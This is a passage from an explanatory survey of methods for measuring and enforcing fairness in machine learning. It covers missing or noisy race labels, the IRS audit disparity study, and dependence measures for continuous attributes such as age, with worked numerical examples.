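| 2 | 10 | −14 to 94 | 18.4 to 115 | No |
| 3 | 30 | −6 to 86 | 21.6 to 135 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | −44 to 76 | 6.4 to 40 | Second covariance is zero |
| 5 | 33.6 | −60 to 60 | 0 to 0 | No |

Under policy 2, the bank favours Black applicants over their neighbours, so the first covariance is positive. Applicants of either race do worse in the poorer neighbourhood, where p is higher, so the second covariance is negative. The true gap of 10 points lies outside the interval from 18.4 to 115. The signs also differ under policy 5, where the interval misleadingly shrinks to a single wrong value.

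Under policy 3, the signs match and the interval contains the true gap, though this interval is wider than the range from the data alone because address is a weak proxy, which makes the linear estimate very large. The bank can combine the two results to place the gap between 21.6 and 86 points. Knowing the two signs rules out a gap of zero, which the data alone could not do.

### Voter files

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter files from six southern states that record race. In each state, they trained a model to predict who voted in 2016, then measured the gap between Black and other voters in predicted turnout, false positive rates and true positive rates. They used 150,000 voters per state and treated race as known for only 1,500 of them.

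The intervals always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and almost always showed its direction. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, and at most 5.5 times. However, the Kallus bounds consistently ran from −50 to 50 points, so an interval 3.8 times narrower is still about 26 points wide. The comparison is also uneven because the Kallus bounds use no labels from the voter file.

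With a random sample of 1,500 labels, a simpler alternative is to calculate the gap from the labelled people alone. If 300 of them are Black and about half of each group gets a positive prediction, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The sign method is more useful when the labelled people are not typical, for example because they chose to answer a survey. This is because the signs of the covariances may be the same for everyone else even if the size of the gap is not.

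### Using the conditions in training

The same conditions can be constraints on a model during training. Elzayn and colleagues minimise prediction error subject to three requirements:

- the linear estimate of the gap, calculated on all the training data, is at most a chosen limit α
- the covariance between race and the decision at the same p is not negative in the labelled sample
- the covariance between p and the decision within each race, averaged over the races, is not negative in the labelled sample

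A second training run reverses the signs, and the analyst keeps the more accurate model. If the requirements hold for the whole population, the true gap is at most α in either direction.

This excludes models like policy 5, which satisfies the zero-covariance condition despite a gap of 33.6 points. It also excludes some fair models. If a bank favoured Black applicants over their neighbours just enough to offset the difference between neighbourhoods, the true gap would be zero, but the two covariances would have opposite signs. The method accepts a model with no gap only if both covariances are zero.

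In a test on Florida voters, again with 1,500 labels, Elzayn and colleagues set limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on each of the three gaps. Their method kept the average gap on test data, over ten trials, within the limit in all 12 cases. Training on the labelled voters alone did not meet the limit in any case. One earlier method for incomplete or unreliable labels met it in one case, and another met it in none.

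When the limit applied to false positive rates, the new method was less accurate than competing methods but reduced the gap much more. When it applied to true positive rates, the new method was more accurate than both earlier methods and reduced the gap further.

Predictive parity is harder to handle because p must be calibrated among the people the model approves, and that set changes during training. Elzayn and colleagues suggest recalibrating p between training rounds, but their theoretical guarantee does not cover this.

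### American tax audits

The main application so far is the tax audit study described in the previous section. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The estimate comes from about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. The weighted estimates of the audit rate are 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. With so many returns, sampling error is tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate of the gap is 0.81 to 0.82 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing each taxpayer's race.

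The bounds of Kallus and colleagues are of little use here. About 0.53% of taxpayers were audited and about 12% are Black, and these two figures alone imply that the audit rate for Black taxpayers minus the rate for other taxpayers lies between −0.6 and 4.3 percentage points. According to Elzayn and colleagues, bounds that also use names and addresses still do not establish which group the IRS audited more often.

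The narrower interval depends on the signs of two covariances. Both were positive in the North Carolina match described earlier, and they stayed positive when the sample was reweighted to resemble the whole country. Matches with voter files in six other states gave similar results. The estimated gap also changed little with recalibrated race probabilities, with race inferred from location alone, or with data from other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

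Elzayn and colleagues could not establish the second sign among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low earners. In the North Carolina sample, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so it fell outside the interval. The national estimate of 0.10 to 0.18 points is therefore less reliable for this group.

Among EITC claimants, both signs were positive and the estimated gap was much larger, at about 2.0 to 2.9 points. Even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

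Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a policy of looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. They simulated other selection rules using data from randomly chosen audits. Under a rule targeting the largest total underpayments, Black claimants would have been audited less often than other claimants.

Elzayn and colleagues also cite some independent evidence from a 2024 working paper, which used a sample matched to records of race and found a racial gap in audits among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

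### Estimating group shares

Another approach needs only the share of Black people among approved applicants and among refused applicants. By Bayes' rule,

P(f = 1 | A = 1) = P(A = 1 | f = 1) × P(f = 1) ÷ P(A = 1)

The bank knows its overall approval rate, P(f = 1), and can calculate P(A = 1) from the two shares. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) estimates these shares using quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a class is in a set of people without needing to classify each person correctly.

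A simple quantification method corrects a classifier's count for its known error rates:

true share = (share labelled Black − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of Black applicants and 10% of others as Black. If it labels 24% of approved applicants as Black, the corrected share is (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. If it labels 45% of refused applicants as Black, the corrected share is 50%. If the bank approves half its applicants, the corrected shares give approval rates of 29% for Black applicants and 62% for others, a gap of 33 points. The uncorrected shares would give a gap of 23 points.

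Fabris and colleagues show that the thresholded and weighted estimators are versions of this approach without the correction. The linear estimator is the version whose correction uses average probabilities instead of labels and applies the same error rates to approved and refused applicants.

Fabris and colleagues avoid assuming that the error rates are the same by using an auxiliary sample of people whose group is known. They apply the bank's model to this sample and train one estimator on the people it approves and another on those it refuses. They then use the two estimators on the bank's actual applicants.

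This assumes that the auxiliary sample and the applicants differ only in their group shares. Among people of the same race who receive the same decision, other characteristics must have the same distribution in the sample as among the applicants. If the Black people in the sample had higher incomes than the bank's Black applicants, or lived in different areas, the error rates could be wrong.

Fabris and colleagues tested the methods by changing the group shares among approved or refused people while keeping the auxiliary sample fixed. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points.

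| Method | US census income data (sex) | COMPAS (race) | Taiwanese credit cards (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count labels (thresholded estimator) | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 |
| Average probabilities (weighted estimator) | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Average probabilities, corrected | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| Assume the shares have not changed | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 |

SLD alternately updates each person's probability and the group shares until both stop changing. It had the lowest error on all three datasets.

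The test suited the corrected methods because it changed only the group shares, as they assume. It was also severe, because the shares varied over nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Even with its assumption met, SLD had average errors of 17 and 19 points on two of the datasets, larger than many of the disparities a bank would want to detect.

Fabris and colleagues also found that two methods could estimate the gap accurately while classifying individuals poorly. This could appeal to a company that wants to measure disparities without recording each customer's likely race. To measure equal opportunity with these methods, the company must also know who would repay, including among the people it refused.

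## How can fairness be measured for a continuous attribute such as age?

A lender usually knows an applicant's age exactly, so missing labels are no longer the problem. A measure of fairness by age should detect unequal treatment at any age, including in the middle of the range, where the zero-covariance condition can miss it.

### Dividing age into bands

The simplest approach is to divide age into bands and apply an ordinary definition of group fairness. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants at each of the ages 25, 35, 45 and 55, and approves 30, 70, 70 and 30 of them respectively. With two bands, whether the approvals count as fair depends on where the analyst puts the boundary.

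| Boundary | Younger band approved | Older band approved | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 57% | Younger applicants do worse |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | No disparity |
| 50 | 57% | 30% | Older applicants do worse |

A bank that audits itself could simply choose 40.

More bands show more detail, but each band contains fewer people. Suppose 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over the ages 18 to 80, and the bank gives every applicant a 40% chance of approval. A one-year band then holds about 16 people, and the margin of error for its approval rate is about 24 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the 63 rates would typically differ by more than 50 points, even though the bank is fair. Five-year bands hold about 79 people each, with a margin of error of 11 points. Equal opportunity counts only applicants who would repay, so each band contains even fewer people.

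### Letting the data choose the bands

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, choose the boundaries that show the most disparity. The user sets the number of bands, and their algorithm, FairGroups, looks for the boundaries that maximise

Σ (band's share of people) × (band's rate − overall rate)²

Weighting by share stops the algorithm from picking out a tiny band with an extreme rate. In the example above, a boundary at 30 or 50 gives a value of 0.013 and a boundary at 40 gives zero. With three bands, the best boundaries are 30 and 50, which separate the three kinds of treatment exactly.

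FairGroups lays a fine grid over the attribute, calculates the rate for every interval, and then tries every combination of boundaries. K-means clustering is faster. It groups grid intervals with similar rates, so it produces unbroken bands only if the rate rises or falls steadily. In the example, K-means would put the 25-year-olds and the 55-year-olds in the same group. On simulated data with five true bands, both methods recovered the bands well when people were spread evenly along the scale. When people were concentrated in the middle, agreement with the true bands was 0.97 out of 1 for FairGroups and 0.80 for K-means.

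The main application was skin tone. Shilova and colleagues used 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to train a model to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "Attractive". They chose this label only as an illustration and acknowledged that the annotations are biased. The model predicted "Attractive" less often as skin became darker. The Fitzpatrick scale, a standard division of skin tone into six groups, gave 0.078 on the criterion above, and the best six bands gave 0.092.

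Bands chosen to maximise disparity in one dataset tend to exaggerate it there, so they need checking on other data. On a second collection of 26,906 photographs, the bands from CelebA still gave a higher value than the Fitzpatrick scale, 0.090 against 0.079. However, the check used the same model's predictions, so it shows only that the bands carry over to new faces.

Choosing bands from the data made more difference when skin tone was described by both lightness and hue. A common division into four groups gave 0.054, while FairGroups gave 0.084. FairGroups also found a second disadvantaged group, with a positive rate almost 20 points below the overall rate, in a part of the colour range where the common division had shown hardly any gap.

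Shilova and colleagues also used the bands to correct the model by making the score distributions more similar across them. The maximal correlation between predictions and skin tone, a measure of dependence explained below, fell from 0.126 to 0.039 with FairGroups and to 0.095 with the Fitzpatrick scale. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to about 78% in both cases. The correction requires each person's skin tone at prediction time, and there is no rule yet for choosing the number of bands. Still, unlike the single-number measures below, bands show which people are worse off.

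### Independence as the target

Measures that avoid bands usually take as their target the stricter condition that f and S are independent, so that f has the same distribution at every age. For approvals, this means the same approval rate at every age, and for scores, it means the strong demographic parity described earlier, which holds at every cut-off. Han, Jiang and colleagues (*Retiring ∆DP*, 2023) argue that the usual gap between averages cannot measure violations of demographic parity precisely, and propose measures that compare whole distributions.

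Real decisions are never exactly independent of age, so an analyst needs a number for how far they depart from independence. In 1959 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi listed seven properties that a measure of dependence between two variables might have:

- It exists for any two variables, as long as neither is constant.
- Swapping the two variables does not change it.
- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It is 0 exactly when the variables are independent.
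- It is 1 when either variable determines the other.
- It stays the same when a one-to-one function transforms either variable.
- It equals the size of the ordinary correlation when the two variables have a joint normal distribution.

Invariance to transformations is useful for S, because the result should not depend on whether the analyst counts age from birth or from 18. It is a drawback for f, because the measure, like ordinary correlation, cannot distinguish a large gap from a negligible one.

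### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation, also called HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, has all seven properties. It is the highest correlation that any transformations u and v of the two variables can produce:

HGR(f, S) = max over u and v of correlation(u(f), v(S))

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui proposed the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation coefficient as a fairness measure for attributes such as age in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (2019), partly to avoid the threshold effects of dividing a continuous attribute into bands.

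For yes-or-no decisions there is a short formula. Transforming a variable with two values only rescales it, so only v matters, and the best v replaces each age with its approval rate m(S). Then

HGR² = Var(m(S)) ÷ Var(f)

In the earlier example with approval rates of 20%, 80% and 20% at ages 20, 40 and 60, the covariance is zero. The variance of the three rates is 0.08 and the variance of the decisions is 0.24, so HGR is the square root of one third, or 0.577.

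When f has more than two values, the calculation uses a table with a row for each value of f and a column for each age. Each cell contains the share of people with that combination, divided by the square root of the product of the row's share and the column's share. HGR is the table's second-largest singular value. (Singular values measure the strength of the separate patterns in a table, and the largest is always 1 here.)

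HGR is difficult to estimate from a sample because the transformations are unrestricted. Giuliani and colleagues point out that if every applicant has a different age, measured to the day, v can map each age to that applicant's score. The sample correlation is then 1 even if age and score are independent. Rounding ages to whole years reduces the problem but does not remove it. For the fair bank with 1,000 applicants and 63 ages, chance alone would produce an HGR of about 0.25.

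Practical methods therefore restrict the transformations or smooth the data. Mary and colleagues train models with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which measures how far the joint distribution of f and S is from what it would be if they were independent. This divergence is an upper bound on HGR². They estimate the distributions with Gaussian smoothing.

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, object that Gaussian smoothing with a standard width may not suit all data. They offer two alternatives:

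- A neural network estimates the χ² divergence, and the model trains to reduce it.
- Two neural networks search for the transformations u and v that maximise the correlation, while the model trains to make that correlation small.

The χ² bound is exact for yes-or-no decisions but can be very loose for scores. If f and S are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, HGR² is 0.81 and the χ² divergence is 4.26. A penalty on the divergence can therefore restrict a model much more than is needed to limit the maximal correlation. The neural estimate of χ² is also not guaranteed to be above HGR², because the network can represent only some functions, which makes the estimate a lower bound on χ². It was above HGR² in Grari and colleagues' simulations.

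*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) restricts both transformations to polynomials, which gives the same answer every time, unlike training a neural network. In tests on three datasets, models trained with the different versions of HGR had similar accuracy, though those trained with the neural version were often slightly less accurate, probably because it overestimates the correlation. The tests cannot show which version measures correlation most accurately, because the true correlation is unknown.

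Even a perfect estimate of HGR can be misleading, because HGR can be high when scores barely differ by age. If scores are 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 at the three ages, HGR is 1 because age determines the score. This problem is specific to scores. If the same three numbers are approval rates, HGR is only 0.017, because most of the variation in decisions is unrelated to age.

HGR also responds to differences in spread that may be harmless. Giuliani and colleagues give an example in which the average outcome stays the same as the attribute rises, but the outcomes become more spread out. Some other, ethically neutral variable might explain the wider spread, and HGR cannot isolate the part of the dependence that affects averages.

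### Generalised demographic parity

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, measure only averages. Let m(s) be the approval rate or average score at age s, and f̄ the overall average. Generalised demographic parity is the average distance between them:

E[ |m(S) − f̄| ]

For the three ages, it is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.267. On average, the approval rate for an applicant's age group is 26.7 percentage points from the overall rate. This figure is easier to explain to a regulator than a correlation between transformed variables, and it shrinks when the gaps shrink.

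With two groups, generalised demographic parity equals 2p(1 − p) times the usual gap, where p is one group's share. Small groups therefore have little effect on it. If 1% of applicants are over 80 and the bank refuses them all while approving 60% of everyone else, generalised demographic parity is only 0.012, while the maximal correlation is 0.12.

For yes-or-no decisions, the measure is zero only when the decisions are independent of age. For scores, it can be zero even when the spread of the scores varies with age, so a cut-off may still approve very different shares of people at different ages.

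Jiang and colleagues compare bands with kernel smoothing for estimating m(s). Kernel smoothing averages over all applicants but gives more weight to those close to age s, so a small change in age never moves anyone from one group to another. The researchers prove that, with the best width, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to N to the power −2/3 for bands and −4/5 for smoothing, where N is the number of people. Reducing this error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with bands and 18 times as much with smoothing.

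In simulations, the choice of width strongly affected the estimate from bands but not the smoothed estimate. Too much smoothing can still hide a disparity. Smoothing the three-age example with a Gaussian kernel that has a standard deviation of 20 years changes the estimated rates to 41%, 47% and 41%, and reduces the measure from 0.267 to 0.03. Too little smoothing inflates the measure, because random variation can only increase an absolute distance. With one-year bands, the fair bank with 1,000 applicants would get a value of about 0.10 instead of zero.

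Jiang and colleagues also used generalised demographic parity as a training penalty. They tested it mainly on two datasets. Adult contains American census records for predicting high incomes, and the sensitive attribute was age. Communities and Crime contains crime rates in American communities, and the sensitive attribute was the share of Black residents. When they kept the measure below 0.02 on Adult, their method beat the alternatives by more than one percentage point in accuracy. On data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, it reduced the measure by at least 80% while lowering accuracy by about 2%. Training with an HGR penalty or an adversarial network was unstable, and a higher λ did not always reduce the disparity.

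Their comparison favours their own method because they judge every method by generalised demographic parity. It still gives some evidence against bands, because results worsened when they reduced the attribute to two categories.

Smoothing becomes much harder when S has several dimensions, because few people have values close to any particular combination. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) addresses this case with a different penalty on variation in the average prediction.

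### Kernel measures

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of people. It asks whether people of similar ages also tend to have similar decisions or scores. A function k measures how similar two ages are, and in the simplest version HSIC is

E[ k(S, S′) (f − f̄) (f′ − f̄) ]

where S and f belong to one randomly chosen person, and S′ and f′ belong to another. If approval does not depend on age, the positive and negative products cancel. If 40-year-olds do unusually well, pairs of 40-year-olds contribute positive products with a high weight, and the total is above zero.

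HSIC can be estimated with a sum over the pairs in a sample, without searching over transformations or training a second neural network. The result depends on the similarity function. With k(S, S′) = S S′, HSIC is the squared covariance, so it is zero in the three-age example. With a Gaussian similarity function for both age and f, HSIC is zero only when the two are independent. HSIC misses higher-order dependence only with simple similarity functions like the product, although *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) describes this as a general difference between HSIC and maximal correlation.

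The main weakness of HSIC is that its size is hard to interpret, because it depends on the width of the Gaussian similarity function for age, and the data do not determine which width is right. In the three-age example, the formula above gives 0.027 for a width of 5 years, 0.006 for 20 years, and 0.00002 for 100 years.

For categorical groups, *FairSplit* (2026) proves that the demographic parity gap is at most a constant times the square root of HSIC. The constant depends on the sizes of the two smallest groups. It is 2.8 for two equal groups and 71 if one group is 1% of the population, so the same HSIC value may rule out a serious gap in the first case but not in the second. The proof does not extend to age.

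### Generalised Disparate Impact

Giuliani and colleagues designed their measure, Generalised Disparate Impact (GeDI), as a complement to HGR. The analyst chooses a few functions of age, such as age and age squared, and finds the combination that best fits f:

f ≈ constant + a₁S + a₂S² + …

GeDI is the sum of the absolute values of a₁, a₂ and so on. Ordinary least-squares regression gives these coefficients exactly, and their individual values show which pattern is responsible for a high GeDI. When the regression uses age alone, GeDI is the absolute value of the slope described earlier.

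GeDI detects only the patterns that the analyst includes. In the three-age example it is zero with age alone. With age squared, the fit is exact:

f ≈ −1.6 + 0.12 × age − 0.0015 × age²

so GeDI is 0.1215. This number has no clear meaning, because it adds a change per year to a change per squared year. It also depends on the scale. If 0 stands for age 20 and 1 for age 60, the coefficients are 2.4 and −2.4, and GeDI is 4.8. The slope for age alone does not depend on where the scale begins, but this advantage disappears once there is a squared term. Giuliani and colleagues report GeDI as a percentage of its value in the original data, which makes comparisons possible within one dataset and one choice of functions.

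In their tests on Adult, with powers of age up to the fifth, an unconstrained neural network had a GeDI on held-out data about four times the reference value from the original data. A penalty reduced it to 0.93 times the reference value, against a target of 0.2, and left accuracy unchanged at 83%. The random forest came closer to the target, at 0.57, but its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%.

Giuliani and colleagues also checked GeDI against the disparity between age bands. Adding higher powers to the GeDI constraint generally reduced this disparity, whatever the number of bands. They attribute the few exceptions to where the band boundaries happened to fall.

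### The expected integral probability metric

A bank may want to prepare one set of features, Z, from its applicants' data and use it in several models. Making the features themselves fair would then be convenient. Giving Z the same average at every age is not enough, because a later model can turn a difference in spread into a difference in scores.

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, therefore compare the distribution of Z at each age with its distribution over everyone. An integral probability metric measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in averages that any function v in a chosen set can find. Averaging this distance over all ages gives

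E over S [ max over v of |E[v(Z) | S] − E[v(Z)]| ]

The chosen set of functions determines what the new measure can detect. If the set contains every function that a later model might apply to Z, that model's generalised demographic parity cannot exceed the value of the new measure. If Z is a yes-or-no decision, the new measure is only generalised demographic parity multiplied by a constant.

For each person, the estimator weights everyone else by closeness in age and compares the weighted features with the unweighted ones. Kong and colleagues choose a set of smooth functions for which the maximum has an exact formula, so they don't need to train an adversary. Because the method smooths only over age, its error does not grow with the number of features. In a simulation with 100 people, the estimator was much more accurate than using two, three or four age bands, and the bias from bands grew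 as their number increased.

As a training penalty, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than penalties based on generalised demographic parity or HGR on both the Adult and the Communities and Crime datasets. Kong and colleagues judged fairness by generalised demographic parity, HGR and mutual information, which makes the result more convincing than a test with only the method's own measure. The other penalties fitted the training data better but did worse on new data, which suggests overfitting. On the Pokec data, where there was less overfitting, all three penalties performed about equally well.

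Methods that used bands did worse. When Kong and colleagues split age into two bands in the Adult dataset, generalised demographic parity eventually stopped improving. Adding bands helped only up to about ten on Adult and three on Communities and Crime.

The guarantee is weaker for approvals than for scores. It covers later models that are smooth functions of Z, but an approval cut-off is not smooth, because a tiny difference in score can change the decision. Kong and colleagues leave less smooth functions and attributes with several dimensions to future work.

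### How the measures compare

The table shows the measures for equal numbers of people aged 20, 40 and 60. In the last column, every 40-year-old scores 0.6, while in each of the other two age groups, half score 0.9 and half score 0.3. The integral probability metric allows any function v with a slope of at most 1, and HSIC uses Gaussian similarity functions with widths of 20 years for age and 0.3 for f.

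| Measure | Approval rates of 20%, 80%, 20% | Scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 | Equal averages, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDI with age only | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Generalised demographic parity | 0.267 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Expected integral probability metric | 0.267 | 0.009 | 0.133 |
| HSIC | 0.013 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.577 | 1 | 1 |

Maximal correlation detects every disparity, but it gives a higher value to a trivial difference in scores than to a fourfold difference in approval rates. It is therefore better for testing whether any dependence exists than for deciding how much that dependence matters. Generalised demographic parity is the easiest measure to interpret for the second purpose, and for yes-or-no decisions it misses a disparity only when it is estimated poorly. A bank that will later apply cut-offs to scores also needs a measure that responds to the spread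 of those scores.

The experiments do not establish which measure is best for training. Most of them use the Adult dataset and the Communities and Crime dataset, and the sensitive attribute in Communities and Crime describes a place instead of a person.

### Error rates and legitimate differences

All these measures can be restricted to people with the same actual outcome. For equal opportunity, Kong and colleagues use only people with Y = 1:

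E over S [ |E[f | S, Y = 1] − E[f | Y = 1]| ]

Suppose the three-age example has 100 applicants of each age, of whom 22, 88 and 22 would repay, and the bank approves 20, 80 and 20 of these and no one else. The approval rate among people who would repay is 91% at every age, so this measure is zero, although generalised demographic parity is 0.267. The estimates for 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds are much less precise, because each uses only 22 people rather than 100.

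When the outcome Y is also a number, such as a crime rate or an exam mark, few people share the same value. In *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Donini and Pontil divide both S and Y into bands. Among people in the same band of Y, they compare how often the model predicts that band across the bands of S.

They tested this on Communities and Crime and on records of 5,000 university students, with income as the students' sensitive attribute and average grades as the outcome. For the students, the average prediction error rose from 15.9% to 17.8%, while the measure of unequal treatment fell from 0.16 to 0.04. On Communities and Crime, the error rose from 8.9% to 10.5% and the measure fell from 0.17 to 0.05.

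Here too, using more bands leaves fewer communities in each combination. Five bands for S and ten for Y make 50 combinations, with an average of about 40 communities in each. In a version with two racial categories, increasing the number of outcome bands from 10 to 20 raised the error for crime from 9.0% to 14.8%.

Conditioning on the outcome also allows for differences that many people would accept. Grari and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where younger drivers make more claims. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of younger and older drivers, and that younger drivers cost it $1,000 a year on average and older drivers $500. To cover its costs with the same average price at every age, the insurer would have to charge an average of $750, so older drivers would pay $250 more than they cost.

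Their alternative, equalised residuals, requires the error Y − f to be independent of age. With prices of $1,000 and $500, the average error is zero for both groups. Full independence would still fail if younger drivers' claims also varied more from person to person, because their errors would be more spread out whatever the insurer charged. A requirement that only the average error be equal at every age is easier to meet and seems closer to the purpose.

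GeDI can also allow some differences, because an analyst can set a separate limit for each coefficient. For example, an insurer could permit prices to fall steadily with age but forbid a sudden rise at 70. Separate limits can reduce accuracy further. The random forest that predicted crime rates explained 46% of the variation in held-out data with one overall limit, and 36% when the constraint allowed only a limited linear trend.

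None of these measures can show whether a difference is legitimate. Equal opportunity and equalised residuals rely on the recorded outcome as a fair standard, which it may not be. For example, if older borrowers default more often because the bank has charged them higher interest, a model can satisfy both conditions and still pass that unfairness on.

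## What happens when a model is trained on noisy group labels?

The measures for age rely on the recorded age being correct. Records of race, sex or education contain more errors, but a bank may have no better data for training a fair model. Its software then equalises approval rates between the recorded groups. Whether this also makes the model fair to the true groups depends on which applicants are mislabelled.

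### Two kinds of error

Let S be the recorded label, which is 1 for applicants the bank's file lists as Black and 0 for everyone else. As before, A is the true group.

In the simplest noise model, the chance of an error in the recorded group depends only on the true group. The file might list 10% of Black applicants as non-Black and 10% of other applicants as Black, whatever their income, address or ability to repay. These two percentages are called flip rates, and they can differ. Typing mistakes would roughly fit this model.

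Errors can also depend on an applicant's features or on the outcome Y. BISG, for example, mislabels Black people most often in wealthy areas. Applicants who expect a refusal may be more likely to conceal their race.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose that a share α of the people in the recorded Black group are not Black, and a share β of the people in the other recorded group are Black. Write b for the true approval rate of Black applicants and w for that of everyone else. If errors depend only on the true group, and the model does not use the recorded label, mislabelled people have the same approval rate as the rest of their true group. Each recorded group is then a mixture:

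rate in the recorded Black group = (1 − α) b + α w

rate in the other recorded group = β b + (1 − β) w

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

Suppose a bank approves 40% of its 200 Black applicants and 70% of its 800 other applicants, and the flip rate is 10% for both groups. The recorded Black group contains 180 Black applicants and 80 others, so α is 0.31. The other recorded group contains 20 Black applicants and 720 others, so β is 0.03. The measured gap is therefore 20 points instead of the true 30, although only a tenth of the labels are wrong.

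Noisy labels distort the measured gap most when a group is small. If only 10 of the 1,000 applicants were Black, the same flip rates would put 9 Black applicants and 99 others in the group recorded as Black. A true gap of 30 points would then appear as about 2.5 points.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, used this formula to train fair models. As long as α + β is less than 1, the measured gap between groups is zero exactly when the true gap is zero. A nonzero tolerance, however, must be tightened. If the bank wants a true gap of at most 10 points, it must allow a measured gap of at most 10 × 0.67, or 6.7 points.

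Dividing the measured gap by 1 − α − β recovers the true gap. This is the linear estimator described earlier, with the recorded label as the only proxy.

Equal opportunity follows the same formula, but α and β must be calculated only among people who would repay. If half of the 200 Black applicants and three quarters of the 800 others would repay, α rises to 0.40 and the factor falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Predictive parity is again harder, because the set of people the model approves changes during training.

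### When the formula fails

Suppose a bank has 100 Black applicants, of whom 40 would repay, and 100 others, of whom 60 would repay. Its model approves exactly the people who would repay, so the true gap in approval rates is 20 points. The bank's file wrongly lists 20 of the Black applicants as non-Black. The table shows how the measured gap depends on who those 20 are.

| Mislabelled Black applicants | Recorded Black group approved | Other recorded group approved | Measured gap |
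|---|---|---|---|
| A cross-section (8 would repay, 12 would not) | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| 20 who would not repay | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20 who would repay | 25% | 67% | 42 points |

The flip rate for Black applicants is 20% in every row. In the first row, the errors are unrelated to repayment and the formula works. In the other two, the errors depend on repayment, and the measured gap can vanish or more than double. A training penalty on the measured gap would not change the model in the middle row, because the measured gap there is zero.

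Equal opportunity holds in all three cases because the model approves everyone who would repay, whatever their group label. In general, errors in the group labels can depend on the outcome without violating equal opportunity, as long as they are unrelated to the decision among people with the same true group and outcome.

The formula also fails when the model uses the recorded label as an input. Suppose the bank with 1,000 applicants adds 20 percentage points to the approval rate of everyone recorded as Black. Both recorded groups now have an approval rate of about 69%. But the increase also goes to the 80 non-Black applicants recorded as Black, and it misses the 20 Black applicants recorded as non-Black. The true approval rates are still 14 points apart, at 58% for Black applicants and 72% for others.

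### Adjusting the constraint

Lamy and colleagues estimate α and β, multiply the tolerance by 1 − α − β, and pass the result to any training software that accepts a limit on the gap. They tested this method on 7,918 records from the COMPAS dataset after reversing the recorded race of a random 15% of people. The model's true gap was close to the intended limit, and its accuracy fell only slightly. Training on the noisy labels without the adjustment produced a true gap well above the limit, and trying to correct each person's label before training reduced accuracy much more than the adjustment did.

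In another test, on 3,738 law school records, Lamy and colleagues simulated members of one group concealing their race 20% of the time, then gave the method wrong values for that rate. Moderately wrong values did little harm. Both tests averaged results over only three runs, and both used label noise that satisfied the method's assumption.

A single factor cannot describe errors among three or more groups. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, instead work back from the recorded groups to the true ones. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the bank approves 128 people in the recorded Black group and 512 in the other. If B is the number of approved Black applicants and W the number of other approved applicants, the flip rates of 10% imply

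0.9 B + 0.1 W = 128

0.1 B + 0.9 W = 512

The solution is B = 80 and W = 560. The bank can recover the group sizes, 200 and 800, in the same way, and dividing by them gives the true approval rates of 40% and 70%. With more groups there are more equations, which the software solves by inverting the matrix of flip rates.

This method estimates numerators and denominators separately, so it also covers predictive parity. During training, Celis and colleagues require the lowest corrected group rate to be at least a chosen fraction, such as 0.9, of the highest.

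They prove that, with high probability, the trained model fits the data at least as well as the best model that is fair to the true groups, and falls only slightly short of the fairness target. The probability depends on the sample size, the noise, the complexity of the model, and how many people in each group get a positive decision. The constants in the bound are very unfavourable. Suppose a linear model has ten features, the flip rates are 10%, approved members of each group make up at least 10% of all applicants, and the ratio may miss its target by 0.3. The bound then becomes informative only with roughly 90 billion applicants. It shows that the method improves with more data, but gives no useful guarantee for the number of applicants a real bank would have.

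### Correcting a finished model

A bank may prefer to keep its model and change some of its decisions. A well-known method for doing this aims at equalised odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay and also among people who would not. The method assigns a probability of approval to each of the four combinations of group and original decision, choosing the probabilities that equalise these rates with the fewest prediction errors.

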